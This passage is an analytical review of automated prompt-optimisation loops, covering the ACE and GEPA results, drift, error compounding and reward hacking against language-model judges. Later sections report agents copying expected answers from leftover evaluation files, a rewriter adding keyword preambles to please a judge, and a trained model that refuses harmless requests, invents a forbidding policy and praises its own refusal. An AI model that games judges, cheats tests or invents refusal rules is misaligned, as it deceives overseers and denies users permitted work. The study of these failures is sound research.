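The itemised updates account for much of the gain. On AppWorld's normal tasks, the average score was 53.3% with the starting prompt, 56.9% when a model rewrote ACE's whole list each time, and 70.3% when ACE added entries instead. The two versions of ACE differed only in how they updated the list, so this comparison is stronger evidence against complete rewrites than the collapse is.

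ACE can do well without correct answers when the task provides other reliable feedback, such as whether a program ran. Without such feedback, it can make results worse. When ACE updated its list during the FiNER test with no correct answers, accuracy fell from the original 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues also had a model write deliberately harmful reflections. Accuracy on FiNER was 78.3% with no harmful reflections, 76.1% when the model wrote them at every fifth update, and 66.7% when it wrote them at every update.

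This seems to conflict with the finding that wrong answers did little damage to prompts, but the two kinds of error were different. A reflection written to mislead is likely to do more damage than a random wrong answer. ACE also collects specific rules, and a wrong rule about how to label a company's accounts does more harm than a wrong example that leads only to general advice.

Long lists also cost more to use. On AppWorld, the target model read more than twice as many tokens per task with ACE as with GEPA, although the provider's discount for repeated text offset most of the extra expense. Zhang and colleagues expect tasks like HotpotQA to benefit more from a few concise instructions than from a long list.

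### Edits that help one task and harm another

In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked at which changes to a prompt went with better or worse results. Their main analysis covered 2,095 consecutive revisions made by DSPy's optimiser with five models on 11 datasets. GPT-4o rated each prompt on features such as clarity and redundancy, and a program searched the inserted text for certain kinds of phrase. Gong and Wen then compared revisions that increased a feature with those that didn't, adjusting for differences in the earlier prompts.

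Four associations remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons:

| Change to the prompt | Tasks | Difference in accuracy gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Step-by-step manipulation, such as joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
| More encouragement to monitor its own reasoning | The same | +6.2 points |
| General instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic word problems | −10.3 points |
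| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic problems | −8.3 points |

These are associations, so the edits may not have caused the differences. An optimiser may add general instructions because a prompt is already performing poorly, and it often changes several things at once. The arithmetic result also comes mostly from MultiArith, where the difference before adjustment was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K, the other dataset in that group. The models already solved 97% of the arithmetic problems on average, so edits could lower accuracy far more than they could raise it.

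The two results for step-by-step manipulation are harder to interpret. In one place Gong and Wen describe this group as two datasets, and in another as a single dataset. In the same group, revisions that lengthened the prompt were associated with larger gains, so length alone can't explain the problem with redundant information.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, changed the prompts directly, which gives clearer evidence about cause. Commey wrote the prompts by hand and tested them on two small models. One task was to extract information as JSON, a strict data format, and another was to answer questions from supplied sources and cite them. These are the numbers of cases passed out of 30:

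| Model and task | Plain prompt | With generic rules | With a full set of improvements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, answers from sources | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, answers from sources | 19 | 22 | 16 |

With the generic rules, Qwen passed 18 more cases on extraction, but its passes on answers from sources fell from 26 to 9. The improvement in extraction is large partly because the plain prompts were weak, and the models often surrounded the JSON with other text. The smaller changes for Llama could be chance, but Qwen's fall is too large for that. The checks looked for citation marks and expected words, so an answer that failed wasn't necessarily false, though it would still have broken the application's requirements.

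Commey also wrote general guidance that told the models to respect each task's format and sources. With this version, Qwen passed 21 of the cases that tested answering from sources and Llama passed 16, both fewer than with the plain prompt. Developers who use one prompt for both kinds of request need to test each kind separately.

Adding a harmless-looking but irrelevant sentence to a prompt can interfere with an instruction that was working. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for prompts that kept the task description and answer format but made GPT-5 mini worse at AIME problems. It added trivia, including the fact that honey never spoils, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the prompt's placeholder for the answer instead of a number. This was a deliberate search for a bad prompt, so ordinary revisions will rarely be as harmful.

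### How far simple search gets

If many prompts improve mainly by gaining general advice, a program might find good ones without studying failures. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a method similar to one Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method has a model write prompts based on randomly chosen examples and keeps the one with the best validation score. It never gives the model the previous prompt or any critique.

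Chen ran this simple search and GEPA on the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini:

| Task | Starting prompt | Simple search | GEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

Simple search and GEPA had the same average to two decimal places, and simple search used 55% fewer runs. With Qwen3 8B, simple search averaged 62.1% and GEPA 62.5%. The comparison also supports GEPA, because another researcher found an average gain of 10.9 points with GPT-4.1 mini, close to the 12.2 originally reported.

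The exact tie shouldn't be given much weight, because most of the figures come from single runs and simple search got a second, longer run on HoVer. Its first run there, with a small budget, scored 45.7%, so Chen reported the longer one, which used about as many trials as GEPA. With the first score, simple search would have averaged 59.6%. On HotpotQA, a longer run raised simple search's score from 59.0% to 63.7%, still below GEPA's 65.0%.

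More searching can also make the final prompt worse. On LiveBench-Math, Chen found that a larger search budget raised validation scores but lowered accuracy on the held-out test, which is consistent with the winner's curse. On IFBench, the winning prompt scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test. Luck probably explains only part of this gap, because the IFBench test deliberately uses kinds of constraint that don't appear in the training data.

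GEPA's prompts were three to five times as long as those from simple search. On PUPA, the shorter prompt stated one general rule for removing private details and did better than GEPA's long list of special cases. GEPA's longer prompt did better on HotpotQA, possibly because GEPA's feedback shows which search went wrong, but Chen didn't test GEPA's parts separately.

Chen suggests that simple search works well because modern models already know how to write prompts. This fits Melcer and colleagues' explanation of their wrong-answer experiment, and the finding in *Simplicity is Enough* that hiding the failures from GPT-5 mattered little on public benchmarks but a great deal on a company's own task. Simple search does show the model some examples, but Chen tested it only on public benchmarks, so it may work less well where the rewriter has to learn an organisation's own rules.

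## How errors build up over rounds

Suppose a prompt has a real fault, such as never telling the target model to report doses. To repair it in one round, the judge has to notice the fault in the outputs, the summariser has to pass it on, and the rewriter has to turn it into a correct rule. If these steps succeed with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, independently of each other, the chance of a repair is

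```
0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336
```

The round therefore fixes about a third of such faults, although each step works more often than not.

A fault that survives one round may be caught in the next. If every attempt were independent, five rounds would repair 1 − 0.664⁵, or 87%, of the faults. But the judge, summariser and rewriter may all be the same model, and a fault that it tends to overlook as a judge may also seem unimportant to it as a summariser. Suppose half the faults are conspicuous, with success probabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, and the other half are obscure, with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The averages for the three steps are still 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but the results are different:

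| | Repaired after one round | Repaired after five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All faults alike, steps independent | 34% | 87% |
| Conspicuous faults | 81% | almost 100% |
| Obscure faults | 9% | 38% |
| Both kinds together | 45% | 69% |

The simple product underestimates what the first round achieves and overestimates what further rounds can add. A loop that makes quick progress at first may have found only the obvious faults.

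Using a different company's model for each step may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are related or both accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

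*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Any group of forecasters would show some correlation, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction, but the paper puts the usual figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. These studies tested models answering the same questions. They didn't measure how strongly a judge's errors correlate with a rewriter's, so the product is still only a rough guide.

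### When a useful gate isn't good enough

A loop can also add new faults. Let *q* be the share of proposed prompts that are better than the current one, *a* the chance that the gate accepts a better proposal, and *b* the chance that it accepts a worse one. If a better proposal raises task quality by *g* points on average and a worse one lowers it by *l*, then

```
expected change per round = q × a × g − (1 − q) × b × l
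```

Suppose 40% of proposals are better, and the gate accepts 70% of the better ones and 40% of the worse ones. With an average gain of 2 points and an average loss of 3, the expected change is

```
0.4 × 0.7 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.56 − 0.72 = −0.16
```

The prompt gets worse by 0.16 points a round, even though the gate is more likely to accept better proposals and 54% of the changes it accepts are improvements. The gate helps, since accepting every proposal would make the prompt worse by a full point per round, but it isn't selective enough. To break even with these proposals, it would have to accept better ones at 2.25 times the rate of worse ones, and its actual ratio is only 1.75. Cutting the acceptance rate for worse proposals from 40% to 30% would turn the loss into a tiny gain.

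Over 20 rounds, the gate would accept about ten changes, while the task quality *J* fell by 3.2 points on average. The log would not show this decline, because each accepted change would have raised the proxy score *Ĵ*. Individual runs would also vary a lot. If every accepted change were worth exactly +2 or −3 points, about a third of 20-round runs would end with a better prompt than they started with. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a loop works.

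The numbers are also likely to change as the loop runs. Once the easy faults are gone, fewer proposals will be improvements, and a bad edit will have more good behaviour to break. With *q* at 0.6, the prompt gains 0.36 points a round under the same gate, but it starts to lose points when *q* drops below 0.46. A loop could therefore improve a prompt for several rounds and then damage it, even if the gate stays the same. Keeping every version and choosing among them at the end limits the damage, though when the test set is small, the version with the best score may just have been lucky.

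### Cases fixed and cases broken

In October 2026, Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counted how many individual cases rewritten prompts fixed and how many they broke. GPT-5 revised each prompt for up to three rounds, and every new version replaced the last one even if it scored worse. The program then usually returned the version with the best validation score. These are the results on held-out test cases, including Hearsay, which asks whether evidence counts as hearsay under American law:

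| Task and target model | Right at first | Fixed | Broken | Right at the end | Share of solved cases kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 35 of 49 | 8 | 9 | 34 | 74% |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 mini | 35 of 49 | 7 | 6 | 36 | 83% |
| IFBench, GPT-4o mini | 17 of 42 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 76% |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 18 of 42 | 12 | 2 | 28 | 89% |
| AIME, GPT-4.1 mini | 16 of 30 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 75% |
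| PUPA, GPT-4o mini | 21 of 38 | 7 | 3 | 25 | 86% |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 mini | 17 of 38 | 10 | 0 | 27 | 100% |

On Hearsay, GPT-4o mini's total fell by only one, but the new prompt broke about a quarter of the cases that had worked. The prompt may not have caused some of these changes, since Mitra and Mahmud also saw answers change when they reran an unchanged prompt, even with the target model's randomness setting at zero. A team checking what a rewrite broke should therefore also run the old prompt twice, to see how many cases change without a rewrite.

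The last column follows from their counts and matches a measure that Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, proposed in January 2026:

```
retention = cases that both the old and new prompts solve / cases that the old prompt solves
drift = 1 − retention
```

The loop stops when drift passes 10%, but it compares each prompt only with the one before. A loop that lost 5% of its solved cases every round would never reach that limit, yet after ten rounds it could have lost 40% of the cases it solved at the start, if no later edit recovered them. Comparing each version with the starting prompt as well would detect this loss.

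The limit is also hard to apply to small samples. Chen and colleagues optimised on 3% of each task's cases, which is only seven or eight for a task with 250. Losing one solved case would therefore exceed 10%. They report accuracy but not retention, so we can't tell whether the limit prevented any losses.

In one of their examples, a prompt for counting text in images drifted from its original wording as its score rose. The third version instructed the model to output the exact number as a numeral, and its average grade was 28.8 out of 100. The seventh version scored 67.9 but no longer required an exact number. Instead, it instructed the model to match "one of the specified target options" and to stay aligned with the scoring rules. A worked example in the prompt still showed what a question looked like, which may be why the model could do the task. Outside the test, though, a user's picture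 would come with no target options or scoring rules.

Mitra and Mahmud tested whether it helps to tell the rewriter what its last edit broke. They used GPT-4o mini on Hearsay, in five runs with this information and five without. In the second and third rounds, an average of 5.2 of the cases used for feedback changed per round without the information. About 2.7 were fixed and 2.5 broken, for a net gain of 0.2. With the information, 3.1 cases changed per round and the net gain was 0.3. The edits became less disruptive, but accuracy on the test cases still fell by more than five points in both conditions.

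These loops were short, and most of the tasks had checkable answers. Commey warns that over months of maintenance, small fixes that each seem harmless can add up to changes that users notice before tests detect them.

### Mistakes that lock themselves in

Wahi's field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026) describes loops that ran for several months on real company work. They used ten suites of test cases, each with 9 to 100 cases. Nine suites covered contract and compliance document review, and the tenth rated code quality in 54 repositories. In the main loop, one model diagnoses failures, a second proposes a small edit, and a third reviews it. The program then tests the edit and keeps it if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall.

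This rule catches large failures. In about fifty rounds, the program reversed six edits that the reviewing model had approved, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But the rule also keeps edits that make no measured difference. If an edit breaks 5% of user requests, a random suite of 17 cases has a 42% chance of including none of them. The edit then stays in the prompt, and later rounds build on it.

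The evidence has serious limits. All the models came from one family, each pass rate came from a single run, and most suites had fewer than 20 cases, too few for Wahi to hold any back for testing. The best evidence that the improvements carried over to new cases comes from the suite of 100, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. The systems aren't public, so others can't repeat the work. Wahi came across the failures while pursuing other goals, so the report is good evidence that they happen but not of how often they do.

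The first of two instructive failures happened in an early prototype of a loop that revised a judge's prompt. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the revisions were meant to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. The rewriter replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose instead of ratings in the required format. The parser, the code that reads the ratings, couldn't find any and silently filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate promoted the prompt with no rubric.

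Giving every item the same score can produce a lower average error than using a judge that scores too high. Suppose three repositories deserve 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. Its average error is 1.33. Giving each repository a 3 lowers the average error to 0.67, but those scores don't show which repository is best.

The gate would then have made the mistake hard to undo. A later proposal to restore the original rubric would have had an error of 0.96, worse than the new prompt's 0.92, so the gate would have rejected it. Wahi writes that a human audit caught the problem, but a table in the same report lists it among the automatic rejections, so it isn't clear what stopped it.

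The second failure began with a wrong reference label. A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by searching the records for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the contract as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It mislabelled one agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses in this way. The target model correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the prompt to prevent such reports, which increased agreement with the labels but made the model worse at reviewing contracts.

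Wrong answers did little harm in Melcer and colleagues' experiment, but Wahi's prompt already contained specific, correct rules that could be deleted because of a wrong label. A mature prompt has more such rules to lose. If no other test case involves the deleted rule, later rounds provide no evidence for restoring it.

Old instructions left in a prompt can also stop a correct fix from working. In another of Wahi's suites, four cases timed out because the prompt told the model to read a reference file that it had no tools to open. The rewriter added an instruction further down not to try this when tools were unavailable, which fixed two of the cases. Moving the new instruction above the original and stating that it took priority fixed all four. This changed both the position and the wording, so it isn't certain which mattered more. Still, if a loop only appends rules, the model can keep following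 an old rule after the correct one has been added.

### Text that models rewrite again and again

A rewriter that returns a complete new prompt each round also has to copy the parts meant to stay the same. Several experiments have measured how text changes when models copy or retell it many times, though they used news, stories and scientific abstracts rather than prompts.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 calls to Gemini 3 Flash. Each call received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Across 100 chains, an average of 8.8 of 26 marked details survived, and the article shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, while quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase"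 usually disappeared within a few steps. In a separate test with ten texts, hedged and assertive versions of the same claims both moved towards moderate certainty, whereas Belem and colleagues' paraphrases mostly became more certain.

An instruction to share the important parts invites omissions, so this experiment resembles repeated summarising more than rewriting. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, instead told small open models to preserve all of the meaning while translating short documents from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. One document described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle onto a car. By the hundredth round through Thai, it described a small car that had received compensation after colliding with a rock. Translation through French did much less damage.

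Rephrasing in English, which is closer to what a rewriter does, also lost facts steadily over 100 rounds. In the translation tests, stricter instructions and near-zero randomness each reduced the loss. With near-zero randomness, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised. Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters, so current models may well preserve more facts.

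Repeated rewriting can also pull different texts towards a common form, called an attractor. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six older models and 20 starting texts. They measured length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), and fitted a straight line between each property's value at the start and at the end:

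```
final value = I + s × initial value
position of the attractor = I / (1 − s)
strength of the attractor = 1 − s
```

For example, if *I* is 60 words and *s* is 0.4, the attractor is at 100 words, with a strength of 0.6. A 200-word text would end at 140 words and a 50-word text at 80, so each would move 60% of the way towards 100.

The pull was weakest when the models rephrased a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. The first step was often a poor guide to later ones. On one task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but more toxic after nine. A single trial rewrite may therefore reveal little about how a rewriter would change a prompt over many rounds.

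Unlike these chains, a prompt loop tests the text, so its gate can reject a rewrite that drops a rule the test cases need. The chains are therefore a better guide to what happens to rules that no test case covers. Perez and colleagues' results suggest that a rewriter that can change the whole prompt will shift it further towards what it tends to write than one limited to small edits, though they didn't test this.

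### Lessons that get worse with updating

The closest evidence on prompt loops comes from agents that keep written lessons in their prompts. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) began with 19 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI family that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten passes through the set, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 repetitions.

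Some decline was likely because the model had already solved the chosen puzzles, and a few of those successes will have been lucky. Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. The average success rate was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. The fall between the first and tenth passes is more convincing than the fall from the rate without notes, because the selection of puzzles could inflate only that rate.

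They then restricted what the model could see or change when it updated its notes:

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Can rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Can only add lessons, and sees the old ones | 50.0% |
| Can add and delete lessons but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Can only add lessons, and doesn't see the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the full records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

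Seeing the old lessons did about as much harm as rewriting them, which the paper calls the most damaging step. Allowing deletions but not edits raised accuracy by 20.8 points over the default. Among the versions that could only add lessons, hiding the old ones raised accuracy by 20.0 points. A mistaken lesson can mislead the model when it writes the next one, even if the original stays unchanged. The same risk applies to a rewriter that always starts from the current prompt.

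More capable agents also got worse eventually. When GPT-5.5 had full control of its notes, its accuracy rose from 78% to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so its notes still helped at the end. The peaks are probably a little too high, because each is the best of several noisy measurements. Optimising the prompt with GEPA recovered only part of the loss, through instructions to distrust the notes.

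These agents kept updating their notes without an acceptance gate, so a loop with a good gate should do better. The results also support keeping the original records and occasionally writing new lessons from them, instead of endlessly revising the last version. But the records keep growing and eventually become too long for a model to read in full.

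## How the loop learns to please the judge

In the failures described so far, prompts mostly got worse because the feedback was noisy, incomplete or wrong. A loop can also fail through reward hacking, even when every stage works as intended. The outputs exploit the judge's mistakes, so the proxy score *Ĵ* rises while task quality *J* stays flat or falls.

To detect this, a team needs an independent measure of *J* from before and after the optimisation. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses the gap between the two quantities:

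```
gap(p) = Ĵ(p) − J(p)
growth = gap(new prompt) − gap(starting prompt)
```

Subtracting the starting gap removes the errors the judge was already making. Both measures must use the same scale. Wahi also wants *Ĵ* and *J* reported separately, because the gap can grow while both improve.

### Luck, leniency and hacking

A prompt that wins by luck has a gap too, but the gap tends to close when the team tests the prompt on held-out cases. An exploit keeps working on held-out cases because the judge makes the same mistake. These cases can therefore expose luck and memorised answers, but they can't expose reward hacking if the same judge grades them.

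Nor does a generous judge necessarily cause trouble. If it gives every output 0.1 more than it deserves, it still ranks all prompts correctly, so choosing by its scores does no harm. With a pass/fail judge the picture is less simple, because the gap changes as the prompt improves. Take the judge from the earlier example, which passes 90% of good outputs (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of bad ones (its specificity). Here are two ways its measured pass rate could rise from 66% to 78% on 100 outputs:

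| | Good outputs | Specificity | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Measured pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting prompt | 60 | 0.7 | 54 | 12 | 66% |
| Real improvement | 80 | 0.7 | 72 | 6 | 78% |
| Reward hacking | 60 | 0.4 | 54 | 24 | 78% |

In both cases, the logged gain would be 12 points and the correction for known error rates would give a true pass rate of 80%. Only fresh expert labels would show that the judge now passes twice as many bad outputs.

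Specificity can fall like this even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose the judge passes 20% of bad outputs written in a plain style and 60% of bad outputs written with headings and confident conclusions. If a quarter of the bad outputs initially use the second style, the judge passes 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 30% of them. If the rewriter then changes the prompt so that the target model always uses that style, the judge passes 60%.

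### Essays that pleased their judge

Later work on this problem repeatedly cites *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024). The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for American college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this five times. Both had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vivid detail, and the writer's voice. Each run used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for both roles.

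Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a humanities background to grade the essays on the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. Another copy of the model, the offline judge, also graded each version without seeing earlier drafts or comments.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last revision. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation can't simply have come from using a model as a judge. Both the judge in the loop and the human graders gave steadily higher scores for grammar and punctuation. On the other three criteria, the human scores either stopped rising after one revision or fell towards the end.

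To find the cause, Pan and colleagues varied whether the author and the judge could each see one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores clearly diverged from people's scores when the author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Seeing earlier drafts can't be the whole explanation, since the judge saw at least one earlier round in every setting. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way. But each setting had only 23 essays, so the experiment could have missed a smaller gap when the numbers differed.

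GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its scores were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores rose in the later revisions.

Unlike the essay experiment, most prompt loops usually have the judge grade each output in a new call, which makes it more like the offline judge. A shared history is therefore unlikely to cause reward hacking in these loops unless developers also show the judge its earlier scores and critiques. The judge's standing preferences are a more likely cause.

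### Wrong answers that look right

A more recent experiment replaced the human graders with checkable answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer grade-school maths questions and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then adjusted the model's weights to favour the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, but accuracy was still about 20%.

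Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, its accuracy was far higher and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. The formula behind the worked example explains why. If *θ* is the share of good outputs, then

```
gap = (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) − θ × (1 − sensitivity)  ≤  1 − θ
```

The gap can't be larger than the share of bad outputs, because the judge can wrongly pass only bad outputs. If a prompt already gets 95% of cases right, the gap can be at most 5 percentage points, but if it gets only 20% right, the gap can be as large as 80.

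Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval produced no inflation and raised accuracy by three points, so the judge's errors had caused the problem. The wrong answers had also become harder to recognise. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic, so a check for padding or strange formatting would have missed them.

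This effect can also occur without changing the weights. In another test, a model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them. Picking the program it rated highest, instead of one at random, raised the share the judge passed from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. An acceptance gate that picks the best of many candidate prompts selects for its judge's approval in a similar way.

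Reward hacking doesn't happen in every training run. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs. The other two showed no inflation. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to optimise against.

### Keywords and cached answers

Wahi's field report on company prompt loops describes a case where the exploit ended up in the prompt. The target model had to find faulty contract clauses and explain the faults, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. It failed one model for leaving out an expected phrase, even though the model had correctly rejected a clause on revenue targets.

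The rewriter changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the favoured terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding faulty clauses.

The size of that jump is doubtful, because the two percentages probably come from different sets of cases. Wahi gives no counts, but 23.1% could be 3 cases out of 13, and 80.0% could be 8 out of 10. A single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both rates, and none of the suites that Wahi describes as scoring explanations this way had more than 19. Some of the increase may therefore reflect easier cases. The wording of the new prompt is better evidence than the numbers, since a compulsory preamble can't help anyone find a faulty clause.

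The report also describes agents that cheated without any change to the prompt. In early tests, they found files left over from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers from them. They scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, but the same system scored 68.1% once Wahi had removed the files and the agents' access to them. The same thing happened on five other suites, where scores without the files ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. Wahi noticed the cheating because the agents passed a case whose reference answer was a mistake that no honest analysis would produce.

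The judge graded correctly here, since the answers did match the references, and a better judge would have given the same 100%. A loop relying on that score would also have had no failures to guide improvements to the prompt.

Feedback can also be wrong because someone has tampered with it. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that manipulated feedback made optimised prompts much less safe, while harmful user queries alone did far less damage.

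### A lenient judge and a strict one

If a loop adapts to its judge, the choice of judge should affect the prompts it produces. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested this on essay questions from Swiss law exams. They used the critique-based method of Pryzant and colleagues for six rounds, once with feedback from a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) and once with feedback from a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). Both judges then graded the resulting prompts on 2,541 questions that had played no part in the optimisation. The table shows how many points each prompt gained over the original, on a scale of 0 to 100:

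| Target model | Strict feedback, strict grader | Lenient feedback, strict grader | Lenient feedback, lenient grader | Strict feedback, lenient grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 6.74 | 5.77 |

Three of the four models scored highest with the strict judge when their prompts had been optimised with the lenient one. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of criticism each judge gave. The lenient judge mostly pointed out what was missing, which led to general advice on how to structure a legal answer, while the strict judge mostly objected to what answers shouldn't have included, which led to narrow prohibitions drawn from particular cases.

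One of those prohibitions refers to "defamation under Art. 303 StGB", but in the Swiss Criminal Code Article 303 covers false accusation, and defamation comes under Article 173. The prompt containing this error still gained almost six points with both judges.

Leniency may not be the cause, since there were only two judges and one optimisation run per combination. The judges also differ in size and training, and Qwen3-32B comes from the same family as two of the target models.

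It is also unclear from the study how much of the gain was real. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible than the weak originals. But ten questions chosen this way are weak evidence about the average, and all the improved answers were longer. The prompts also scored well with the other judge, which makes a quirk of one judge a less likely explanation, but both judges could still share a preference, such as one for length.

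### Training weights against a judge

Training a model's weights against a judge optimises for the judge's scores far more strongly than a few rounds of prompt revision do, so it can show where such optimisation leads. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, then trained other models to score highly with the small judges. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first.

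Every judge that scored immediately led to reward hacking. The trained models eventually got almost full marks from their own judge, while the scores the large model gave them fell. A bigger judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and giving the judge a separate rubric for each request didn't prevent it either.

When the judges had learned to reason from the large model's own reasoning, the scores that the large model gave kept rising. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the most successful model and found that it had learned to fool the large model too. It refused harmless requests, invented a policy that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. In a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 graded, this small Llama model beat the reference model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues rewrote the large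 model's judging instructions several times to target the trick, but the large model still failed to detect it.

Agreement with the large model on ordinary outputs didn't predict which judges would resist exploitation. A judge that scored immediately using rubrics had an agreement of 0.90, but it led to reward hacking as measured by the large model. A smaller reasoning judge had an agreement of 0.86 and led to rising scores from the large model. A team that selects its judge by agreement alone could therefore choose the more exploitable one.

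The false refusals could not have been detected from the scores alone. A prompt loop has the advantage that an instruction to refuse everything would be visible in the prompt. But the keyword preamble was visible too, and someone still has to read the prompt and understand what an odd instruction is for.

### Why distance doesn't settle the risk

These examples optimise against a judge in three ways. Training changes the model's weights, selection picks the best of several outputs, and prompt optimisation changes the instructions. Wahi's framework shows why we can't rank their danger by how far each can move a model from its starting behaviour, which would make training the most dangerous.

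The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. Distance does limit the damage. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width *M*, then

```
change in gap ≤ M × √(distance / 2)
```

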